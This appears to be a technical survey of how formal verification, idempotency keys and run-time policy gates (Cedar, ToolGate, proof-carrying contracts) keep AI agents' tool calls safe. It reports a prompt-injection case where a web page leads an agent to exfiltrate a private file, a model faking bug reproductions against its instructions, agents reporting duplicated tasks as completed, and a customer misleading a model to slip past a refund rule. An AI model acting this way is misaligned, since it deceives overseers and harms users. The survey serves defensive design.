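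In a separate comparison on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper. It succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the wrapper and 58% for the baseline. It produced duplicates in 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the wrapper and 42% for the baseline.

The wrapper computes each key from the agent, the action, its data and a time window, which would cause errors with refunds. If a customer returns two cups at 20 euros each and both refunds fall in the same window, they get the same key, and the tool drops the second. If a retry falls in the next window, it gets a new key, and the tool pays twice. The scaffolding can avoid both problems by creating a key once for each intended refund.

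Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking before a retry also has a limit that no better model can remove. The agent sees a time-out and then an unchanged balance both when the request never reached the tool and when it is still on its way. To complete the refund in the first case, the agent must send the request again at some point. But if the original request arrives after the second one, the tool carries out both. If every attempt has the same key, the late original does no harm.

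Li tested nine recent models on six simulated services in 25,930 runs. When only the reply went missing, the six strongest models, told to do everything exactly once, duplicated the action in just 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request arrived late, the same models duplicated it in 56%. Li then gave four of the nine models tools that accepted a key for every write:

| Failure | Duplicates with the original tools | Duplicates when every write accepts a key |
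| --- | --- | --- |
| The action succeeded, but the reply went missing | 9% | 4% |
| The action succeeded, but the tool reported a server error | 21% | 6% |
| The request took effect after the time-out | 61% | 9% |
| A batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

These rates cover only cases where a failure occurred, so they don't measure how often real agents duplicate actions. Among late requests that the agent resent, none of those resent with the original key led to a duplicate, compared with 68% of those whose first attempt had no key. In two cases the model changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1", and both times the action happened twice. It is safer for ordinary code to set the key, just as it sets the customer's identity from the login.

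Waiting before the check is a good substitute only if the delay has a short, known limit. When requests arrived 90 seconds late, waiting 120 seconds gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even assuming a limit of one hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. The agents' own reports were also unreliable, since they described the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

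### Safety, liveness and the size of the search

The repaired `Refund` action records the refund and moves the money in one step, but real code that uses an outside payment provider needs two. If the tool records the key but crashes before it pays, every retry finds the key in `used` and pays nothing. The customer never gets the money, yet `Once` and `Limit` both hold. To prevent this, the tool can mark the key as pending and repeat its request to the provider, with the same key, until the provider confirms the payment.

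`Once` and `Limit` are safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. A run that violates one does so at a definite step, so a finite list of steps is enough to prove the violation. "Every accepted refund eventually reaches the customer" is a liveness property. A finite run can't violate it as long as the tool could still pay. A counterexample to a liveness property is a run in which the required event never happens, because the run either loops forever or gets stuck.

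Such a loop is easy to find in the refund model, since every reply could go missing. Liveness proofs therefore need a fairness assumption, for example that an agent eventually gets a reply if it keeps trying. A cap on retries avoids the assumption but weakens the guarantee, as it did for the agent loop.

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) had an AI agent write coordination rules for groups of agents and checked them with TLC. It left out liveness because some loops are legitimate. For example, a reviewer may reject a draft any number of times. It did check for deadlock, a state in which no agent can take another step. Deadlock occurs at a definite point in a run, so TLC can find it like any other safety violation.

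State explosion is the main obstacle to all such searches. If each agent can be in one of three positions, two agents have 9 combinations and ten agents have 59,049, before counting amounts, balances and messages in transit. In *S-Bus*, a full search with three agents covered 20,763,484 states, and the search with four agents used a reduced model.

People therefore check bounded instances, such as two agents, one order and a few amounts. The search covers every run within these bounds but none beyond them. Xia and colleagues allowed at most three waiting messages per channel by default, and had TLC report any run that exceeded the limit as a violation instead of silently dropping it. The earlier induction covers any number of agents for the repaired refund tool, because each refund is now a single step.

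Wayne describes a trade-off between breadth and fidelity in choosing whether to check a specification or test the system. A specification check covers every run of an abstract model of the system, while property-based tests cover a sample of the real system's runs. A bounded model checker for code, such as Kani, checks the code itself but has more detail to search.

### Descriptions written by AI agents

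A model check is useful only if the description matches the code, as the crash before payment shows. Writing an accurate description of a large system used to take experts months. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) gave this job to AI agents, mostly Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The agents read a system's code, documentation and bug reports, write TLA+ descriptions and invariants, and run TLC on them.

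Specula compares a description with the code in both directions:

1. The agents add recording commands to the code and run it. TLC then checks that each recorded run is possible in the description. If it isn't, the agents correct the description or the recording.
2. An agent could make every recording fit by writing a description that permits almost anything. TLC therefore also checks the corrected description against the system's invariants.
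3. When TLC finds a violation, the agents try to force the same sequence of events in the real code, for example by adding pauses, and save the result as a test.

The second check caught such a mistake in Kudu, a database that keeps copies of a log on several machines. An agent had changed the description so that a machine always overwrote the end of its log when a message arrived. The changed description matched every recording, but TLC showed that a delayed message could delete an entry the system had already committed. In the correct version, the machine overwrites entries only when they conflict.

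Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, of which 207 were new. At the time of writing, Cheng and colleagues had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. One of the bugs was a deadlock in the GCC compiler's library for parallel programs. It had gone unnoticed for at least five years because it occurs only if one thread finishes a task at a particular moment.

TLC found 200 of the 249 bugs, and the agents noticed the rest while reading and modelling the code. Half of the counterexamples had nine steps or fewer. This is encouraging for bounded searches, although such searches find short counterexamples more easily than long ones. A typical system took 3.7 hours and cost $57 in model use.

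About half of the violations that reached the third stage turned out to be errors in the description or the invariants, so trying to reproduce them is essential. Specula also depends on a capable model. On five systems, it found 62 bugs with Opus 4.8 and 10 with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. In six other cases, Sonnet 4.6 faked a reproduction by putting the running system into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade.

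A search that finds no violation is much weaker evidence than a reproduced bug. Recorded runs can miss behavior. If the refund tool never crashed between saving the key and paying during those runs, a description that merges the two steps would fit all of them. The agents also choose which behavior to model and which invariants to check. Over 99% of their invariants were safety properties, so apart from deadlocks, Specula rarely checks whether a system eventually does what it should.

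### Model checking agent protocols

*Systematization of Knowledge* (late 2025), a survey of MCP security, described formal verification in this area as a largely open problem. Several groups have since applied model checking to agent protocols. *AgentRFC* (2026) turned 11 security principles into TLA+ invariants and found 20 violations in models that combine two protocols.

In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined five protocols, including MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), which agents use to delegate work to each other. They translated the specifications into TLA+, linked each rule to its source text, and replayed TLC's counterexamples on real software where they could. They reported 35 findings about the specifications, supported by 80 tests of implementations, and 30 more failures that appear only when protocols or servers work together.

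Their main example involves two MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and one that reads files. A page contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by reading a private file and sending its contents out through the first server. Every message is valid, and neither server breaks its own rules.

A counterexample can come from a flaw in the specification, an error in the model, or a passage that allows two readings, and Zheng and colleagues separate these cases. They call a failure a protocol violation only if it breaks a rule the specification marks as mandatory. Some of their other checks test for protections that the specifications don't include, so those findings depend on a judgement about what a protocol should require. *A2ABreak* (2026) reports eleven weaknesses in A2A that an attacker can exploit even when every implementation follows the specification, and formally verifies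 three of the proposed fixes.

Xia and colleagues then tested whether checked coordination rules help agents at run time. On 48 tasks, 62.5% of the AI-written rules passed TLC at the first attempt, and the rest passed after at most four rounds of repair based on counterexamples. On 15 tasks, agents got stuck in 14.1% of runs when their rules had passed TLC, compared with 31.1% when the rules had not.

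TLC had found no deadlock in the checked rules, so the remaining 14.1% reflects differences between those rules and the running system. The agents received the rules in their prompts. Ordinary code blocked messages and locks that the rules didn't mention, but it didn't enforce the order of the steps, so an agent that took them in a different order could still deadlock the whole group.

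## Checking each call while the system runs

A run-time gate can enforce rules that agents might otherwise ignore, such as the order of steps in a coordination plan. It is ordinary code between the model and the tools, and it handles each call in four steps:

1. It intercepts the call before the tool does anything.
2. It evaluates a condition on the call, the login and the current state.
3. If the condition holds, it runs the tool. Otherwise it refuses and returns an error to the model.
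4. It records the call and the decision.

The refund wrapper gates a single tool, but a company with many tools can put one gate in front of all of them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, argues for this in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. Prompt injection can defeat rules in a prompt, and checks scattered across the code of many tools are hard to audit.

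Like the refund proof, a gate depends on every call passing through it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built at the data company Redpanda. The paper points out that hiding a tool from the model is not enough, because a hidden tool may still be callable. The gate can also hold a call until a person decides, and it refuses the call if no decision arrives in time. The approval has to cover the exact call, because otherwise the agent could send 500 euros after a manager approved a refund of 50.

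### ToolGate's contract for each tool

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds a gate directly on Hoare triples. The gate keeps a trusted state S, a list of entries that each have a key, a value and a type, such as the key `location` with the value "New York" and the type text. Every tool t has a contract {P} t {Q}, where P is a condition on S, and Q is a condition on S and the result the tool returns. In Hoare's version, Q describes the state after the code has run.

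A call goes through these steps:

1. When the model asks for a tool, the system searches the tool descriptions and ranks the ten best matches.
2. It removes every tool whose P is false in S and rescales the scores of the rest. If three tools score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first one fails, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4.
3. It picks a tool with these probabilities, generates the arguments and runs the tool.
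4. It checks the result against Q. If Q holds, the result goes into S and back to the model. If not, the system discards the result, leaves S unchanged and tries another tool.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first service reports 72 degrees and sunshine, but its Q also requires the humidity, so ToolGate discards the answer. A second service includes the humidity, and ToolGate accepts its answer.

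Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real MCP servers. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 15 of the 33 repository-management tasks (45.45%), while the best baseline, a planner called ToolChain*, completed 13 (39.39%). In financial analysis, ToolGate completed 36 of 40 tasks and the best baseline completed 34. Each of these differences could easily be due to chance. However, ToolGate beat the best baseline in all three areas with all four models tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

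They also switched off parts of the gate:

| System, with GPT-5.2 | Average success in the three areas |
| --- | --- |
| ToolGate | 57.0% |
| ToolGate without the P check | 52.5% |
| ToolGate without the Q check | 46.2% |
| ToolGate without either | 37.6% |
| ToolChain* | 51.5% |

The Q check contributed more than the P check, even though it rejected fewer calls. P stopped 17.6% of all calls, often because the model had invented a value such as a file identifier. Q rejected the results of another 11.8%, and more than half of these were empty, which services often return with a success code. The benefit probably comes mostly from noticing useless answers early and trying something else. This helps complete tasks, but none of the experiments counted harmful actions.

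### A rejected result does not undo a payment

Discarding a weather report does no harm. Suppose instead that the refund tool pays 50 euros on order A17 and returns a reply without the `remaining` field that Q requires. ToolGate discards the reply, so S still records 30 euros refunded, although the customer has now received 80. ToolGate then tries the next suitable tool. If that tool also issues refunds, the customer may get another 50.

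For actions like this, every condition that protects the money has to be in P or in the tool itself. If Q fails, the system should check the actual balance or retry with the same idempotency key, but it should never switch to a different payment tool.

ToolGate's safety theorem covers only the gate's own records, so it does not rule out the double payment from the shop's bank account. It counts a step as safe if an accepted result satisfies Q and updates S as specified. ToolGate accepts a result only if Q holds, and then makes exactly that update, so the theorem is true almost by definition.

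P also has gaps. In the published algorithm, the gate tests P before the arguments are generated, so P can't include `refunded + amount ≤ paid` unless the amount is already in S. The rejection figures include invented identifiers caught by P, so the software may check arguments too. The gate also tests P against S instead of the shop's database. If another agent has refunded 50 euros since the gate last read the order, P can hold for S even though it is false for the order. Barke and Murali recommend that a monitor record when it observed each fact and require a fresh observation if the fact may have changed.

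### What "weakest precondition" means in ToolGate

The main text of ToolGate requires the current state to satisfy wp(t, P). In Dijkstra's notation, the second argument is the condition that should be true after the code runs. Read that way, wp(t, P) means that the tool's precondition, P, will still be true after the call, so the same call could run again.

For a refund of 50 euros on A17, P is `refunded + 50 ≤ 80`. Replacing `refunded` with `refunded + 50` in P gives the condition that must hold before the refund, which is `refunded + 100 ≤ 80`, or `refunded ≤ −20`. No valid order satisfies this, so a gate that enforced it would block a refund the shop owes.

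An appendix defines wp(t, Φ) differently, as the condition that P holds, the tool returns a result satisfying Q, and Φ is true of the updated S. ToolGate is allowed to call the tool if this condition holds when Φ is replaced by "true". The definition is sensible, but the gate can't evaluate it before the call because it refers to the result. Dijkstra calculated the weakest precondition from the program's text, but a gate in front of somebody else's service usually doesn't have that text.

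The published algorithm tests only P, so the wrong formula probably didn't affect the experiments. But a call that passes the filter may still fail, as the 11.8% of calls that failed Q show, although the paper's wording suggests otherwise.

### Cedar and default deny

Cedar, the authorization language developed at AWS, is already used in a commercial access-control product for agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the product left preview in March 2026. A gateway intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request against the customer's policies. Customers can write the policies in Cedar or have the service generate them from plain language.

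Here are two refund rules, adapted from an AWS example:

```
permit (principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
        resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount < 200 };

forbid (principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
        resource)
when { context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
         < context.system.now };
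```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does:

| Request | `permit` applies | `forbid` applies | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 euros, order from last week | Yes | No | Allow |
| 250 euros, order from last week | No | No | Deny |
| 50 euros, order from four months ago | Yes | Yes | Deny |

The second request fails because Cedar denies requests by default. The order of the rules makes no difference. Cedar has no loops, so every evaluation finishes. It also keeps no state between requests.

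AWS concludes from a similar pair of rules that the gate will deny any refund more than 90 days after the order date. This conclusion holds only if the date is right. `context.input` contains the arguments of the tool call, which the model fills in, so a customer who convinces the model that an old order is from last week gets past the rule. The date should come from the shop's database, just as the customer's identity comes from the login.

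Errors can also disable a `forbid` rule, because Cedar ignores any rule that refers to a field missing from the request. If a call omits `orderDate`, Cedar ignores the 90-day rule and decides by the `permit` rule alone. Cedar's validator compares the rules with a schema in advance and rejects any that could fail this way. Making a recent order date a condition of the `permit` rule is safer still, because a missing date then leads to a refusal.

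AWS's posts explain how the product works, but they are not independent evidence that it prevents harm. Millstone and colleagues tested a different gate, which also uses Cedar for its basic decisions, by comparing agents with and without it on simulated versions of the business systems Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure when protected data reached the agent, a protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden action went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate was 57.6% without the gate and 0.2% with it.

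The share of tasks the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. But useful completions without a leak or forbidden action rose by about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 35. This suggests that agents without the gate completed many tasks in ways they shouldn't have. The prototype is based on Redpanda's own production system, so these results aren't independent either. The tests also didn't cover rules about earlier calls or cumulative totals.

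### Comparing two policies with a solver

Cedar has no loops or memory, so software can translate a set of policies into a formula for an SMT solver. The shop can then find out exactly what a change to its policies would do.

Suppose a manager asks for refunds of "at most 200" instead of "under 200". For an amount a in whole euros, the solver gets two questions:

| Question | Formula | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
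| Does the old rule allow anything the new one denies? | a < 200 and not a ≤ 200 | No such amount exists |
| Does the new rule allow anything the old one denies? | a ≤ 200 and not a < 200 | Yes, a = 200 |

If we add a ≠ 200 to the second formula, no solution remains. The two policies therefore differ only when the amount is 200 euros. Tests with refunds of 50, 150 and 300 euros would have shown no difference.

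The comparison also depends on the data type. "Under 200" and "at most 199" are equivalent for whole euros, but if the shop accepts cents, 199.50 satisfies only the first.

Adding a condition to a rule can unexpectedly make it more permissive. In an example from AWS, bulk discounts apply to orders of 50 or more items, except on limited-edition products. An editor narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount. The comparison tool labels the new version "more permissive".

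The same method finds rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be in the Gold and Platinum tiers at once. It also finds `permit` rules that a `forbid` rule cancels completely. But it can't determine whether 200 euros is the right limit. Millstone and colleagues make the same point about their own policies, which humans remain responsible for getting right.

### How AWS checked Cedar itself

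All of this relies on Cedar's engine applying its rules correctly. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) details the method mentioned earlier, in which the team proves properties of a Lean model and tests the Rust production code against it.

The Lean model had 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 lines of production code, and the proofs took another 5,714. The team proved seven properties:

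- A `forbid` rule that applies always leads to a denial.
- If no `permit` rule applies, the engine denies the request.
- If the engine allows a request, some `permit` rule applied.
- The order of the rules and any duplicates don't affect the decision.
- When the engine skips rules that can't matter to a request, the decision stays the same.
- Rules that pass the validator never cause a type error, provided the requests fit the schema.
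- Every evaluation finishes.

For the comparison with Rust, a program generated millions of random inputs and ran both versions on them. It first made a schema, then data that fit the schema, then policies and requests about that data, because independent random policies and requests would mostly have referred to things that don't exist. These tests ran for six hours a day. Other tests checked properties of the Rust code directly, for example that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy.

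| Method | Bugs found |
| --- | --- |
| Writing the Lean model and its proofs | 4, all in the validator |
| Running Lean and Rust on the same inputs | 10, of which 6 were in authorization decisions and 4 in the validator |
| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11, of which 6 involved the parser, 2 the formatter and 3 the promise that validated rules cause no type errors |

One of the four bugs found using Lean could make the validator run forever. Disselkoen and colleagues think it would have been hard to find by testing. The parser had no Lean model, so the proofs could not have revealed its six bugs.

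Most of the authors worked at AWS, but the code, model and tests are public, so outsiders can repeat the checks. The team tested the Rust code instead of proving it correct because, in 2024, they thought the tools for verifying Rust directly were too limited. Recent progress on SymCrypt suggests this may be changing.

### Ten refunds of 199 euros

The rule "under 200" allows a refund of 199 euros. It also allows ten such refunds on ten orders, for a total of 1,990 euros. Cedar can't detect this on its own because it evaluates each request separately.

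One remedy is to make history part of the current state. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that people often use Cedar with an entity store, which holds facts about users and resources. The shop could store each customer's refunds for the day as `total` and require `total + amount <= 200`. The first refund passes, but the second would bring the total to 398, so the gate refuses it. A solver can still analyse this rule, since `total` is just another number. But the system must check and update the total in a single step, as it must for two parallel refunds on one order.

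In August 2026, AWS added a second remedy, described in *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026). AgentCore now accepts policies about earlier events in a session, written in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can check whether an event happened within a time window or whether something has been true since an event, and it can count events or add up their values. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that the Dogwood interpreter computes the result from the event history and passes it to Cedar as an ordinary field.

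With such rules, the shop can block large refunds unless a manager approved them within the past hour. The rule should compare the order number and amount with those in the approval. Otherwise, an approval for 20 euros would also cover 2,000. Barke and Murali describe a similar monitor that blocks a refund of 127 dollars because the customer hasn't sent the item back yet. The agent then changes its plan and asks for confirmation of the return first.

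Rules that depend on earlier calls are easy to get slightly wrong. InfoQ retells an AWS example in which three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive under a total cap of 5,000 before any of them has finished. If the rule adds up responses, the total is still zero each time, and all three go through. Adding up requests instead means the third is denied, but a transfer that later fails may still use up part of the cap. The count also includes the current request, so a rule that forbids refunds once the count reaches three allows only two.

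The shop's bigger problem is how a session is defined. The application chooses the session's identifier, and a new identifier starts a new count. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends one session per conversation for most purposes, and one per user for limits that should cover several conversations. With one session per conversation, a customer who opens ten conversations can again collect 1,990 euros. Even with one session per user, adding or changing a temporal policy ends the open sessions, and the new ones start with an empty history. No time window can exceed 24 hours, so a monthly limit has to stay in the database.

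AWS introduced rate limits on the gateway at the same time. They apply per user across all tools, models and agents behind it, so they don't depend on the session identifier. However, they limit consumption, such as requests and tokens, and ten refunds take so few requests that they could stay within the limits.

According to InfoQ, Cedar's analysis tools don't work on temporal rules, which is why AWS created a separate language. The shop can catch the ten refunds with a Dogwood rule, but it can't use those tools to prove what a change to the rule does. For a fixed limit on money, a total in the database seems better, because it persists across sessions and the tools can still analyze a rule that checks it. Dogwood is more useful for rules about order, such as requiring approval before payment.

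### What a monitor can't enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that if a monitor can only watch a program and stop it, it can enforce only safety properties. Rules about past events can be safety properties, and Basin et al. (2012) give history-based access control as an example.

A monitor must decide whether to stop a run using only the steps so far. If it stops the run after some sequence of steps, it also rejects every possible continuation of that sequence. So the sequence must already contain a violation that no later step could repair, which is what it means to violate a safety property. For "the total never exceeds 200", the monitor can stop the run just before the refund that would break the limit.

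While the system runs, a monitor cannot detect a violation of a liveness property such as "every accepted refund eventually reaches the customer", because the money could still arrive later. Nor can the monitor enforce the property by stopping the system, since that would prevent the refund from arriving.

A gate for tool calls is slightly more flexible than Schneider's monitor because it can refuse one call and let the agent continue. But refusing calls can't make a payment happen, which requires code that acts, such as the refund tool that repeats its request until the payment provider confirms it. Monitors that can insert actions as well as suppress them can enforce some properties beyond safety.

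A deadline turns the promise into a safety property. "The money arrives within three days" is definitely false once the third day has passed without a payment. A monitor can detect this and alert someone, but it can't prevent the violation by refusing a call, because the passage of time causes the violation. InfoQ lists liveness properties among AWS's plans for Dogwood, and enforcing them will require more than permitting and denying calls.

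A monitor also cannot check some secrecy rules, because it examines only one run. Whether an answer reveals a secret can depend on what the answer would have been if the secret had been different. In one trial by Millstone and colleagues, the gate removed the protected records, but the agent drew conclusions from the number of rows returned.

### When two monitors disagree about the same run

Barke and Murali warn that monitors can disagree about the same run, which matters most for rules about a run's history. Their example is a resource that only one agent may hold at a time, so no agent may acquire it again before it is released.

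Suppose the resource is the right to edit order A17. A parent agent acquires it and then hands the work to a subagent. One logging system records the parent's release when it hands over, and another records it when the subagent has finished:

| Log 1 | Log 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Parent acquires A17 | Parent acquires A17 |
| Parent releases A17 | Subagent acquires A17 |
| Subagent acquires A17 | Subagent releases A17 |
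| Subagent releases A17 | Parent releases A17 |

The first log satisfies the rule, and the second violates it at the second line. Both monitors apply the rule correctly, and the agents did the same things in both cases.

Barke and Murali conclude that translating a run into a log needs its own careful definition. For the shop, this means stating in the contract whether handing over an order counts as releasing it, and having ordinary code write the log entry at that moment. If the agents report their own releases, the monitor's verdict depends on what the models report.

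## Requiring a proof with every call

A policy engine decides each call by rules written in advance, so whoever writes them has to foresee every situation in which a permitted call could do harm. Another kind of gate requires the agent to submit, with each call, a proof that the call is safe in the current situation, and the gate only checks the proof.

The idea dates from the 1990s, when Necula and Lee wanted an operating-system kernel to run programs from untrusted sources (*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, 1996). *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes the general method. The recipient of the code publishes a safety policy. The supplier computes a verification condition, the same kind of formula that Dafny computes, and sends a proof of it with the machine code. The recipient recomputes the formula from the code it receives and checks the proof against it. Finding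 the proof may be slow or need human help, but checking it is quick, and the code then runs without further safety tests. If someone alters the code on the way, either the check fails or the altered code still meets the policy.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this division of labour to individual tool calls. The paper is a version 0.1 preprint from October 2026, so details may still change.

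### A family hires a travel agency's agent

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission. The contract has three clauses, which must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
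- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agency earns 300 euros once the rooms are confirmed and the consulate grants the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets this money back. Until then, a program called the Airlock holds the 300 euros and the passport. It also runs the agent in a sandbox and carries out all the agent's tool calls.

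Formally, a contract consists of these parts:

| Part | What it is | In the travel contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State space | Everything the contract refers to | Money committed, ratings, bookings, passport recipients, visa, time |
| Constraint C | The condition that must always hold | The three clauses |
| View | The part of the state that the agent sees | Everything except the passport's contents |
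| Tools | Operations the agent may request | Rate a hotel, book, download mail, send the passport, settle |
| Control step | An operation that only the Airlock runs | Start the contract, or end it with a refund |
| Stop test | A check of whether the contract is inactive | True before the start and after the end |

Each tool T also has a transition model, D_T(i, s, s′), which is true if the state s′ may occur at some point during a call to T with input i that starts in state s. The model has to include outside changes, such as mail that arrives during the call. It may include states that never occur, but it must not omit any that do.

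No formula can express whether a hotel suits a family. When the parties sign the contract, they therefore appoint an expert, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to accept its ratings. The clause then refers only to the recorded rating, which ordinary code can look up. This makes the clause enforceable, but the rating can still be wrong, and a hotel could write its description to get a higher one.

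### What the agent has to prove

The agent usually doesn't know the whole state. It knows the view v, and it knows that the contract has held so far. The obligation for a call therefore covers every state that fits this knowledge:

```
For every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s):
    1. at least one state s′ satisfies D_T(i, s, s′), and
    2. every state s′ with D_T(i, s, s′) satisfies C(s′).
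```

Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a second hotel with a good rating. In the original contract, the amount of a booking is a cap that already includes fees. During the call, the committed total either stays at 900 or rises by the cap. Now change the example so that the hotel adds a fixed fee of up to 150 euros, which is part of the state but not of the agent's view:

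| Booking | Totals the proof must cover | All within 2,000? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000, fees included | 900 and 1,900 | Yes |
| 1,200, fees included | 900 and 2,100 | No |
| 1,000 plus the unseen fee | 900, and 1,900 to 2,050 | No |
| 950 plus the unseen fee | 900, and 1,850 to 2,000 | Yes |

The agent can prove the first and last bookings safe. For the other two, the obligation is false, so a correct checker will reject any attempted proof. The third booking would have been harmless if the fee was 40 euros, but the agent can't distinguish that state from one where the fee is 150 euros. It could first use a tool that looks up the fee and records it in the view. If the fee is at most 100 euros, the agent could then prove the booking safe.

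Line 1 of the obligation prevents a vacuous proof. Suppose the transition model for bookings covers only amounts up to 1,500 euros, because nobody knows what the booking service does with larger ones. For a booking of 5,000 euros, the transition model lists no states. Line 2 is then true because there are no states to check, so without line 1 the agent could make the booking even though nobody had described its effects.

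Line 1 can also add preconditions. The transition model for settling the contract lists states only if the trip is arranged and the visa granted. To collect the 300 euros, the agent must therefore prove that it has reached this goal.

For a single known state, lines 1 and 2 together are the weakest precondition of the call for C, with the transition model in place of the program text. The obligation requires this precondition to hold in every state the agent can't rule out. Unlike Dijkstra's version, the precondition requires C to hold throughout the call, not only at the end, and doesn't require the call to finish.

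Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a dishonest agent. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the Airlock rejects the proof. The agent asks the expert, who gives the hotel a 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded 5. Later, an email contains an instruction to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the agent can't prove that call safe either. The Airlock stops these calls without having to detect the commission or the prompt injection.

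### Proofs based on an old view

While the agent works on a proof, the state may change. The Airlock handles this as follows:

1. It runs a control step, reads the state and publishes a numbered view.
2. The agent submits a tool, an input, the number of the view it used, a limit n and a proof.
3. The Airlock writes out the obligation itself and checks the proof, while it continues to run control steps and publish new views.
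4. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the call, provided that at most n control steps have passed since the view and no other call has run.

The proof must cover every state reachable within n control steps. Suppose a metered service can add 10 euros to the committed total during each control step, but nothing during a booking. With 900 euros committed, the agent can prove a booking of 1,000 safe for n = 10, since 900 + 100 + 1,000 = 2,000, but not for n = 11. A larger n gives the agent more time but makes the obligation harder to satisfy.

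The rule about other calls prevents the overpayment that occurred when two agents read the same refund total. Suppose an agent submits two bookings of 1,000 euros, each with a proof based on a view that shows 900 euros committed. The first booking raises the total to 1,900 euros, and the Airlock rejects the second because its view is older than the latest call. The drawback is that the agent can't prepare several calls in parallel and needs a new proof after each call.

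Control steps can also act to keep the contract, which a gate that only refuses calls can't do. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of cloud computing jobs with a spending limit. Suppose the limit is 100 euros, the bill is 80, the jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to 5 minutes. The constraint C requires that enough money remain for the shutdown, and it holds because 80 + 2 × 5 = 90, which is below the limit. The control step can wait at most another 5 minutes before it must stop the jobs, because 80 + 2 × 10 = 100. In the travel contract, a control step enforces the 30-day deadline in the same way, by starting the refund early enough.

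### Two theorems and seven assumptions

The commitment theorem states that C holds from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The proof is by induction, like the one for the refund wrapper. Each operation starts in a state that satisfies C. If the operation is a control step, someone has proved in advance that it preserves C. If it is a call, the accepted proof covers the actual starting state and every state that can follow.

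According to the completion theorem, a contract of the standard form has at most one of three outcomes: it never starts because its starting conditions aren't met, the Airlock settles it from a state where the goal holds, or the Airlock terminates it under the agreed conditions. Once the agent has a valid proof of the goal, the family can't block the payment. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. But these are safety guarantees, so they don't ensure that the agent finds a proof or that the bank completes the transfer.

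Both theorems rest on the first four assumptions below. The other three extend them from the Airlock's records to the world, and to every possible agent:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements | The checker has a bug |
| Coverage | Transition models include every state that can occur | A hotel charges a fee that nobody modelled |
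| Control | The control step starts the contract in a state satisfying C and preserves C | It waits too long before a deadline |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Someone changes the amount after the check |
| Fidelity | The state stays a true description of the world | A payment is missing from the records |
| Adequacy | If the state is a true description and satisfies C, the world is safe | C limits hotel costs, but safety means a limit on the whole trip |
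| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has the credit card number |

None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent, so the parties can examine the Airlock and the tools once and then replace the agent without examining them again.

Ciliberto and colleagues have published definitions and machine-checked proofs in Lean 4, in a repository that links them to the paper's results. Lean can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that a real hotel behaves as its transition model describes. The paper includes no experiments with working agents. The session with the dishonest agent is an illustration, and its proof scripts are only schematic. The researchers propose a future evaluation that would measure whether agents find proofs in time and complete useful work at an acceptable cost. It would also count rejected calls,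 because an Airlock that rejected everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

### Compared with a policy engine

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that policy engines have to forbid some acceptable plans. Their example is a rule that limits each of the three nights to 600 euros. It keeps the total within the budget of 2,000 but forbids a first night at 900 followed by two at 500 each, which would cost 1,900. With proofs, the agent could choose this plan.

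The example is a little unfair to policy engines, because Cedar can evaluate a rule that compares a stored total plus the new amount with 2,000, and that rule would allow the same plan. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a policy engine can enforce the exact condition if a program can decide it and someone has worked it out. The shop's refund limit meets both requirements, so requiring a proof for each refund would add work without allowing any more refunds.

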